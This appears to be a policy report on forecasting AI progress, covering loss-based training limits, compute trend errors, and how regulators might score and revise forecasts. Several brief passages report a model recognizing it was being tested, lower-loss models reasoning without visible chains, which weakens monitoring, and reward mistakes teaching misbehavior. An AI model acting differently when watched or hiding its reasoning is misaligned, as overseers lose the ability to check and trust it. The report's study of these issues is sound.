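Fable 5.2's loss is less than a third of GPT-6.2 Astra's, but this doesn't mean that it predicts text three times as well. Each company uses its own text and units. OpenAI tests on its own source code, and some kinds of text are easier to predict than others. Kaplan acknowledges that only the shapes of the curves are comparable, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

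Tokens cause a further problem. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte file equally well. One company divides it into 250 tokens and reports an average loss of 0.8, while the other divides it into 400 tokens and reports 0.5. The total is 200 in both cases. Dividing by the length of the file in bytes removes the difference:

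bits per byte = total loss / (number of bytes × ln 2)

Both models score about 0.29 bits per byte. OpenAI staff replied to such criticism that the adjustment was easy. It is easy when both models are tested on the same text, but it can't make a test on OpenAI's code comparable with a test on Anthropic's data.

### Kaplan's case against relying on loss

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based partly on perplexity, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three problems with using it as a limit.

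Loss does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3's capability score was 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had the same loss, yet their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

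This is a serious problem for forecasting as well as limits. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A regulator who tracked only loss would have seen almost no progress in that period, even though reasoning models transformed what AI could do.

Loss can also exaggerate a speed-up. In 2026, improvement in capability scores hasn't accelerated nearly as much as improvement in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR researchers' hypothesis that this gap arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so a model that predicts each token better won't necessarily gain as much from working through a long problem.

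Kaplan's next concern is that companies could easily game the measure. A developer could raise the measured loss without making the finished product worse by changing how it finishes pretraining, adding other training goals or leaving a mismatch between the format of its training data and that of the test. Customers don't choose models by their loss, so a bad figure wouldn't hurt the developer, whereas a company that wanted a lower capability score would have to sell a worse model or lie about it. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the extreme example of a model that could never produce the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity however capable it was.

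Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives, although deliberately raising it on a known text would be easy. A company has a strong reason to inflate its loss if officials use the figure to enforce a limit, and much less reason if they only include it in an industry statistic.

The remaining objection applies only to limits. If a limit stopped developers from lowering their loss any further, they would probably put more reinforcement learning into smaller models, and might even move ordinary text prediction into that stage to avoid the limit. Kaplan thinks this would be more dangerous, because Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and a mistake in one environment's rewards can teach a model bad behavior. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behavior, where lower scores are better, its four recent models scored 3.19, 3.10,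 2.79 and 2.67, from the smallest pretrained model to the largest.

Four models from one company are weak evidence, and Kaplan concedes that Fable 5.2, the best performer, was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested. OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which is a risk because it makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors also improve with better pretraining.

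### How much progress loss leaves out

Ivanov tried to measure how much capability improves when loss stays the same. The sample was 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov tested the pretrained version of each on text newer than any of its training data, adjusted for differences in tokens, and fitted an equation of the form

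capability = c₀ − c₁ × loss + c₂ × release date

The equation accounted for 90% of the variation in scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval: 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so scores at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast (95% interval: 35% to 75%).

If this holds for closed models, a strict limit on loss could slow progress by about half at most. Forecasters could also use the equation to combine a forecast of loss with a separate forecast of everything else. For example, if loss stopped falling because data ran out, the best open-weight models would still gain about seven points a year.

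Ivanov doesn't know whether the result applies to closed models. Anthropic's figures suggest that the leading labs can sometimes do better. Claude's score rose 10.5 points in the eight months between 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet with no change in loss, or about 16 points a year on a similar scale. Developers under a loss limit would also work harder on post-training, and Ivanov's sample can't show how much that would add. Ivanov's figure may be inflated, though, because open-weight developers can train on the output of better closed models and the leading labs mostly can't.

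### What a common loss series would need

The companies' own tests can't be pooled, so an industry-wide series needs a shared text that no model has trained on. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a discussion among OpenAI researchers, reports that the company tests on its own code because it is text the researchers "know is not out there". Other labs can't use OpenAI's code, and OpenAI would have an unfair advantage if they did. A neutral body would have to commission or collect new text, written after the training cutoff of every model in the comparison, and keep it secret. Evaluators who already work inside the labs could run the test there, so the labs wouldn't have to hand over their models and would have less chance to copy the text.

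The text should cover several languages and subjects as well as code. Ord worried that recent models look better on OpenAI's test because developers now train them on more code. Ivanov found that replacing code with web text or a mixture of other sources barely changed the estimate, which partly addresses this concern. But losses on individual datasets agreed less well, so an industry series shouldn't rely on a single dataset.

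The test also needs enough text to detect small changes. For example, the loss of OpenAI's newest internal model is only 0.029 below that of GPT-6.2 Astra. If average loss varies between documents with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is about 0.01 for a test on 1,000 documents and about 0.001 for one on 100,000. Testing every model on the same documents would remove much of this error from comparisons.

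Secret test text eventually leaks or becomes outdated, and scores on its replacement can't be compared with earlier ones unless testers run some older models on both texts. Suppose an old model scores 0.50 bits per byte on the old text and 0.55 on the new one, and a new model scores 0.44 on the new text. The new model's loss is 20% lower than the old model's on the same text, so it would score about 0.40 on the old text. This assumes that the percentage differences between models are the same on both texts, which testers could check by running several older models instead of one.

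The testers would also have to agree on which version of each model to test. Loss falls towards the end of pretraining as developers reduce the learning rate (which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters), so a version saved too early looks worse than the finished one. The testers could sensibly use the last version before reinforcement learning and give every model the same amount of preceding text, measured in bytes. Diffusion language models would need separate treatment, because their reported losses are usually only upper bounds on the true loss.

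Each result should come with the date pretraining finished, the training compute, the number of unique tokens and the capability score after post-training. The date matters because the delay between training and release varies. Raschka wanted to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training FLOP. With those figures, a forecaster could tell whether a model improved because its developer used more chips or because of better methods or data.

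## How accurate have past forecasts been, and what makes the trends break?

Forecasters have predicted the world's supply of AI chips fairly well a year or so ahead, but they have done much worse on the size of the largest training run and the speed of algorithmic progress. Some errors came from extending a trend that later changed, and others from bad data about the starting point. Better records from companies could have prevented many of the data errors but few of the trend errors.

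### The doubling every 3.4 months

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. OpenAI expected this pace to continue in the short term, according to Scharre's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security.

Training compute grew more slowly than OpenAI's trend line projected. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, extended the line and compared it with newer models. The line had reached 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP when OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and GPT-3 used less than a fifth of that. By the end of 2022, the line would have reached 10^27 FLOP, about 50 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The largest known training run came close to 10^27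 FLOP only in 2026, with GPT-6 Astra.

Much of this error came from the choice of data. Scharre cites a 2022 study of 98 models by Sevilla and colleagues, which found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. Around late 2015, a few developers began training models with 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as earlier leading models, and compute for these larger models then doubled only about every ten months. OpenAI drew its trend line from a small 2012 model to AlphaGo Zero, a very large 2017 model, and so treated a single jump as part of a steady trend.

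Others soon argued that such growth could not last. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated that by 2021 or 2022 the largest run would cost $20 billion, roughly the most a private company could spend. Lohn and Musser calculated that the cost would exceed US GDP by June 2026, or by May 2027 if computing per dollar doubled every two years. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, if it hadn't already.

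Lohn and Musser were right that compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months, but developers slowed down long before they ran out of money. GPT-4's final training run cost only about $50 million in 2022. Lohn and Musser also expected future progress to depend more on algorithms and specialized applications than on much more compute, and they advised policymakers to invest in talent instead of simply outspending rivals on computing power. Compute for the leading language models has grown roughly 10,000-fold since 2020, according to Epoch AI. A government that expected rapid growth to end with the 3.4-month doubling would have been badly prepared.

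### Forecasts of cost and efficiency

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a widely read forecast of when AI might transform the economy. Cotra expected the largest training run to cost between $300 million and about $1 billion by 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in 2025, cost $490 million to train.

Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress was much less accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's assumption of about 30% a year with Epoch AI's estimate of 200%, a threefold gain. Together with smaller errors, this meant effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 230.

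This was mainly an error in the data. Cotra relied on Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study and then assumed that progress on general abilities would be slower. Astral Codex Ten argues that matching AlexNet had become easy, with few improvements left to find, whereas language models still had many. Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the least researched part of the model. The size of the error is still uncertain because later estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely.

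In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered similar forecasting questions about the price of computing, the cost of the largest AI experiment and the efficiency of training an image classifier to match AlexNet. Hadshar, writing with the tournament's organizers, compared the price and cost forecasts with Epoch AI's estimates and found that some forecasts for the end of 2024 were already inaccurate in 2023. Both questions were about records, which can move in only one direction, so forecasts that failed this early must have underestimated progress.

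Secrecy probably contributed to the error on cost. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022 but released it in March 2023, after the tournament had closed. A regulator with confidential access to OpenAI's records could have given the forecasters a better starting point. The efficiency question, like Cotra's model, relied on progress on a 2012 image task, so even a perfect forecast would have given regulators little information about language models.

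### A thousand times GPT-4

In March 2024, Scharre projected that the largest training run would use about 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 by the late 2020s or early 2030s. If better algorithms are included, its effective compute would be a million times that of GPT-4. The main projection assumed that training compute would keep doubling every seven months and costs every 9.7 months. To reflect the limits of companies' budgets, a second version lengthened the doubling time for costs by 1.5 months each year, a figure Scharre called arbitrary.

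The table works out what both versions imply for 2025 and 2026, with costs in 2022 dollars.

| Year | Constant growth | Slowing growth in cost | Largest known run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7.4 × 10^26 FLOP, $650 million | 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP, $410 million | Grok 4: about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, $490 million |
| 2026 | 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP, $1.5 billion | 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, $720 million | GPT-6 Astra: nearly 10^27 FLOP, cost unknown |

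Scharre's projection with the arbitrary slowdown has been accurate so far, while the version that continued the trend is now about 2.4 times too high. Two models are too few to show that Scharre chose the right rate of slowdown, and someone may have trained a larger model in secret. But assuming some slowdown was better than assuming none. If Scharre had used Epoch AI's current figure of fivefold growth a year, the projection for 2026 would have been 13 times too high.

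The headline claim is still plausible. GPT-6 Astra used almost 50 times as much compute as GPT-4, so the largest run has to grow another 21-fold for the claim to hold. That would happen in 2028 if compute grew fivefold a year, or in late 2031 if it grew 1.8-fold a year, the recent rate for known record runs. Scharre's range of dates includes both.

### AI 2027's forecast for 2025 and 2026

AI 2027, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a leading AI company that automates its own research. Its compute figures come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025).

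| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| World AI compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | About 20 million sold, 12 to 16 million running |
| Leading company's average compute in 2025 | 1 million H100-equivalents | OpenAI grew from 0.39 to 1.74 million during the year |
| Leading company's compute costs in 2025 | $16 billion | OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion |
| World AI compute, end of 2026 | 40 million H100-equivalents | About 45 million sold by September, if sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year |
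| Largest run finished by February 2026 | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (largest known) |
| Largest run finished by March 2027 | 2 × 10^28 FLOP | Nearly 10^27 FLOP by September 2026 (largest known) |

Dean was close on how many chips would exist and how many the leading company would have, but forecast a largest training run eight times the size of any known by February 2026. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project likewise judged compute growth mostly on pace, except possibly for the largest training run. The group was very unsure, but its best guess was that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.

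The most likely cause is a wrong assumption about how companies divide their compute. Dean estimated that OpenAI used 40% of its compute for training runs in 2024 and only 4% for research experiments. Epoch AI later estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. Dean had labelled this part of the forecast a best guess, and one confidential figure from OpenAI could have corrected it.

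### Why errors grow with the horizon

An error in the growth rate compounds over time, unlike an error in the starting point. Scharre points out that if GPT-4 cost twice as much as Epoch AI estimated, every later projection is too low by a factor of two. The 95% interval for the doubling time of compute was 5.7 to 8.6 months. By 2030, eight years after the starting point, projections using the two ends of that interval differ by a factor of about 50.

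Growth rates are hard to measure because there are few large companies and each trains few record-size models. Suppose a forecaster has one observation a year for n years and fits a straight line to the logarithm of compute. If single observations typically lie a distance σ from the true line, the standard error of the fitted line h years after the last observation is

standard error = σ × √(1/n + (h + (n − 1)/2)² / S), where S = n(n² − 1)/12

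The second term under the square root grows with the forecast horizon. If a typical observation is off by a factor of two, σ is 0.3 in base-10 logarithms. The table gives the factor by which the extended line could be too high or too low, at 90% confidence.

| Years ahead | Five years of data | Ten years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3× | 2.2× |
| 3 | 6.5× | 2.7× |
| 5 | 13× | 3.5× |

A forecast of 10^28 FLOP, made five years ahead from five years of data, has an uncertainty range of about 8 × 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP. Even this range assumes that the true growth rate stays constant and that the forecaster knows how noisy the data are.

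A longer data series helps only if the trend stayed the same throughout. OpenAI had about five years of data in 2018, but the trend changed during that period. Later estimates of how fast compute for the largest training runs was growing range from a doubling every 5.2 months (fivefold a year) to one every ten months (2.3-fold a year), depending on the years and models in the sample.

Pooling figures from several companies can reduce the noise without using older data. If five labs each supplied a comparable observation every year and their deviations were independent, σ for the average would fall by a factor of √5. The error five years ahead would then shrink from a factor of 13 to about three. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because labs share suppliers and copy one another, and an average is a poor guide to the single largest run.

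### When companies change how they use compute

A forecaster can project a compute trend correctly and still misread it, because companies move compute between pretraining, post-training, experiments and serving customers. Dean expected pretraining to fall from 60% of the leading company's training compute in 2024 to 40% in 2026 and 10% in early 2027.

Suppose a lab's training compute grows fivefold a year for two years, from 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, while pretraining's share falls from 90% to 20%. Total training compute grows 25-fold, but pretraining compute grows only 5.6-fold, from 9 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A regulator who put the 25-fold increase into a scaling law for pretraining would greatly overestimate the fall in loss.

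The same shift can make a forecast impossible to score. Transformer reported that Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Outsiders can't check this against GPT-6 Astra's total compute because they don't know how much of it was pretraining.

Even the compute behind a single model has become ambiguous. Outsiders generally believe that OpenAI built GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 on the same pretrained model, according to the AI Futures Project, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. If so, adding up the full compute of each model would count the shared pretraining three times, while counting only the new compute might suggest that OpenAI had almost stopped scaling.

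Total capacity has a similar problem, because its uses can grow at different rates. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew 4.5-fold during 2025, but research and development took only about half of it, a smaller share than in 2024. If the 2024 share was 65%, for example, research compute grew about 3.5-fold and compute for customers about 6.5-fold. A forecaster of future capabilities would need the research rate, while one studying how widely people use AI would need the customer rate.

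The biggest recent change was in the extra compute that reasoning models use when they answer, which earlier forecasters had left out. Astral Codex Ten notes that Cotra's model did not measure it. The change more than doubled the yearly rise in the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but no test for a break in training compute would have detected it.

### How companies respond to rules and forecasts

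A compute threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it. They can do this by training a slightly smaller model, moving work to a stage the rule doesn't count, or choosing a favorable counting method. When they do, the trend the regulator used to set the threshold changes.

Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10^26 FLOP, which is California's threshold. The models may have needed less compute, and California's lighter duties are a weak reason to limit a flagship model, so the figure doesn't show that the company was avoiding the law.

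A regulator with exact figures from many companies could test whether they are keeping training compute just below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Without a threshold, about as many models should use 0.8 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP as use 1.0 to 1.25 × 10^26, because both ranges span the same ratio. If each of 14 models were equally likely to fall in either range, 12 or more would fall in the lower one less than 1% of the time. Outsiders' estimates of training compute are too imprecise for this test, since those inferred from benchmark scores are off by more than a factor of two on average.

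Regulation can also split one trend into two. US export controls keep the most advanced AI chips from Chinese companies. Scharre calculated in 2024 that if the controls worked perfectly and their technical limit stayed fixed, companies restricted to older chips would pay about ten times as much by 2027 as companies with the newest chips for the same training. Better algorithms would still let them match frontier models two to three years later. A worldwide average would describe neither group well, and a change in enforcement could alter the gap between them within months.

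Forecasts also affect the supply of chips. Dean reported that TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, expected demand for AI to grow 50% a year and planned to expand its packaging capacity about 1.6-fold a year. If a chipmaker expects modest growth and builds factories to match, its limited capacity can hold growth down to what it forecast. An official forecast of a slowdown could have the same effect if suppliers believed it. A forecast of a shortage could lead labs to order chips early, which would bring the shortage on sooner.

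Companies may respond to a forecast in ways that make it wrong. Keeping forecasts secret wouldn't prevent this, because companies will also respond to the rules based on them. Regulators can state whether a forecast assumes current rules or includes companies' likely reactions to a proposed change. For a proposed threshold, they could publish two counts of what it would cover, one for each case.

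### Could AI-driven research speed up the trend?

AI systems that help develop better AI could make progress faster than past trends predict. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year and research then becomes twice as fast, two years of progress fit into one and the yearly fall becomes ninefold. In general, if research becomes m times as fast, a yearly gain of a factor of a becomes a factor of a^m.

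In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. That steady rate is hard to reconcile with the company's other statement, which attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organizational investment.

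Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu said in an interview published on November 29 that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*).

Both statements could be true. Suppose improvements become harder to find, so that a lab has to double its research effort every year to keep progress steady. If extra staff and chips multiply that effort by 1.4, AI tools have to multiply it by a further 1.43. AI would then be a major factor in every new model, yet the capability index would show no acceleration. Alternatively, the October report may have covered a period before the gains Kavukcuoglu had in mind, or one of the statements may be wrong.

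In a randomized trial by METR, open-source software developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. The AI Futures Project had not seen this result when it wrote AI 2027, and later decided that it had overestimated the starting speed-up. Its estimate for late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for early 2025. The overestimate was mostly an error in the data, so it is weak evidence about whether the trend was wrong.

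Anthropic's technical staff later reported a median twofold speed-up in coding. Research as a whole would speed up less. If coding takes 40% of a researcher's time and becomes twice as fast, while everything else stays the same, the whole job becomes only 1.25 times as fast. Faster coding also doesn't shorten the time researchers wait for chips to run their experiments. Staff surveys may be unreliable too, as direct measurements in METR's trial suggest by giving a much less favorable result.

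The following data from Google DeepMind would help to decide whether AI has sped up its progress.

| Data | Result that would suggest a speed-up | Result that would suggest none |
|---|---|---|
| Capability scores by the date training finished, with research compute and staff numbers | Scores rise faster than growth in compute and staff can explain | Scores rise about as fast as growth in compute and staff would predict |
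| Randomized trials of whole research projects, with and without AI | Projects with AI reach the same result much sooner | AI speeds up coding but not the project |
| Training runs comparing old and new methods at equal compute, repeated every six months | The six-monthly gain keeps growing | The gain stays constant |

No single row is enough on its own. Gains from new methods could grow because the lab hired more researchers, and a trial could find that projects finish faster even if each new project achieved less than the last. But if all three rows pointed the same way, the result would be hard to dispute.

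Regulators could also watch how labs divide their compute. In AI 2027, automated researchers have more ideas than chips to test them on, so the leading company raises the share of compute for experiments from 6% in 2026 to 35% in late 2027. A similar shift at several real labs would be an early warning of automated research, though it could also mean that researchers found experiments more useful than large training runs.

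### Scenarios, break tests, scores and revision dates

A regulator can prepare for a break in a trend without knowing when it will come. It can publish a few scenarios that each change a named input, and give each a probability, instead of publishing a single central forecast. The scenarios in the table start with a largest training run of 10^27 FLOP and cover two years.

| Scenario | Compute growth per year | Algorithmic gain per year | Largest run after two years | Growth in effective compute |
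|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower scaling | 1.8× | 3× | 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP | 29× |
| Return to the 2020–2025 trend | 5× | 3× | 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP | 225× |
| Slower scaling, but research twice as fast | 1.8× | 9× | 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP | 262× |

A regulator that tracks only compute can't tell the first scenario from the last, although effective compute grows nine times as much in the last. The regulator therefore needs at least one measure of algorithmic progress or capability in its regular data.

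Scenarios should include trend breaks whose timing forecasters can already estimate. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs, which will probably stop getting longer around 2027. Forecasters can include the resulting slowdown in compute growth in their main scenario and treat faster chip purchases as the exception.

Models should also use ranges for growth rates. Cotra's model used fixed values for algorithmic progress instead of probability distributions. Marius Hobbhahn, a critic cited by Astral Codex Ten, thought this made the model overconfident. Ranges would have shown early on how much the result depended on one poorly studied input.

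The regulator can decide how to identify a break before the data arrive. For example, it could forecast an 80% range for each year's growth and declare a probable break if growth falls outside the range on the same side two years in a row. If the ranges are accurate and the years are independent, this has a 2% chance of happening in any given pair of consecutive years. The test should use each year's growth rather than the total since the base year, because one unusual year could push every later total outside its range. Half-yearly data would reveal a break sooner but would be noisier, especially because there are so few large models.

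Scoring encourages forecasters to give honest ranges. One standard method, applied to the base-10 logarithm of compute, gives an 80% range from l to u the score

score = (u − l) + 10 × (distance of the outcome outside the range)

Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives a range of 5 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^27 FLOP and another gives 2 × 10^27 to 5 × 10^27. If the outcome is 3 × 10^27, the first scores 1.0 and the second scores 0.4 because its range is narrower. If the outcome is 10^27, the first still scores 1.0, but the second scores 3.4 because the outcome falls outside its range.

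Forecasters in past contests often gave ranges that were too narrow. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* lists compute questions among the biggest surprises and finds that when forecasters were too optimistic, they usually missed by a lot. Errors have gone in both directions. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, analyzed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, participants underestimated leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half but overestimated the top score on a coding test, predicting 88% when the result was 81%.

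The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions, counting 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. This is more accountability than most commentators offer, but a simple count of hits is less informative because easy or difficult predictions could produce the same success rate.

Scoring a forecast also requires checking its assumptions. Lohn and Musser estimated that GPT-4 would take at least 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, less than twice Epoch AI's later estimate. But they assumed a model with about ten times as many parameters as leaks suggest GPT-4 has, so their roughly correct total is weak evidence that the method would work again.

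Scoring rules should be fixed in advance because reasonable choices can change the result. Dean's forecast of 18 million H100-equivalents for 2025 was slightly low compared with chips sold and too high compared with chips running. The AI Futures Project found that progress was at 58% to 66% of the pace in AI 2027 when it weighted each category equally, but 75% on average when it weighted each prediction equally. The results differ because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute. The scorecard *Situational Awareness* (2026), which grades a 2024 essay of that name, lists the evidence that would change each of its verdicts.

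Fixed revision dates prevent a regulator from updating only when the new figures suit it, and they let companies plan for when a threshold might change. With five years of data, the earlier trend line could be wrong by a factor of 3.3 after one year and 6.5 after three, so an annual revision is a sensible minimum. The regulator should also make an extra revision if the trend fails a break test.

Forecasters should keep the old forecast, its data and its code each time they make a revision. The AI Futures Project found an error in a graph it had published with AI 2027. AI's progress on longer coding tasks was at 66% of the predicted pace when measured against the faulty curve, but at 104% when measured against a central trajectory from the original model. Measurement methods also change. In November 2026, Epoch AI adopted a new statistical model for its Capabilities Index, according to its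 *Our latest work*. To check predictions made on the old scale, forecasters need scores calculated the old way or a conversion between the two scales.
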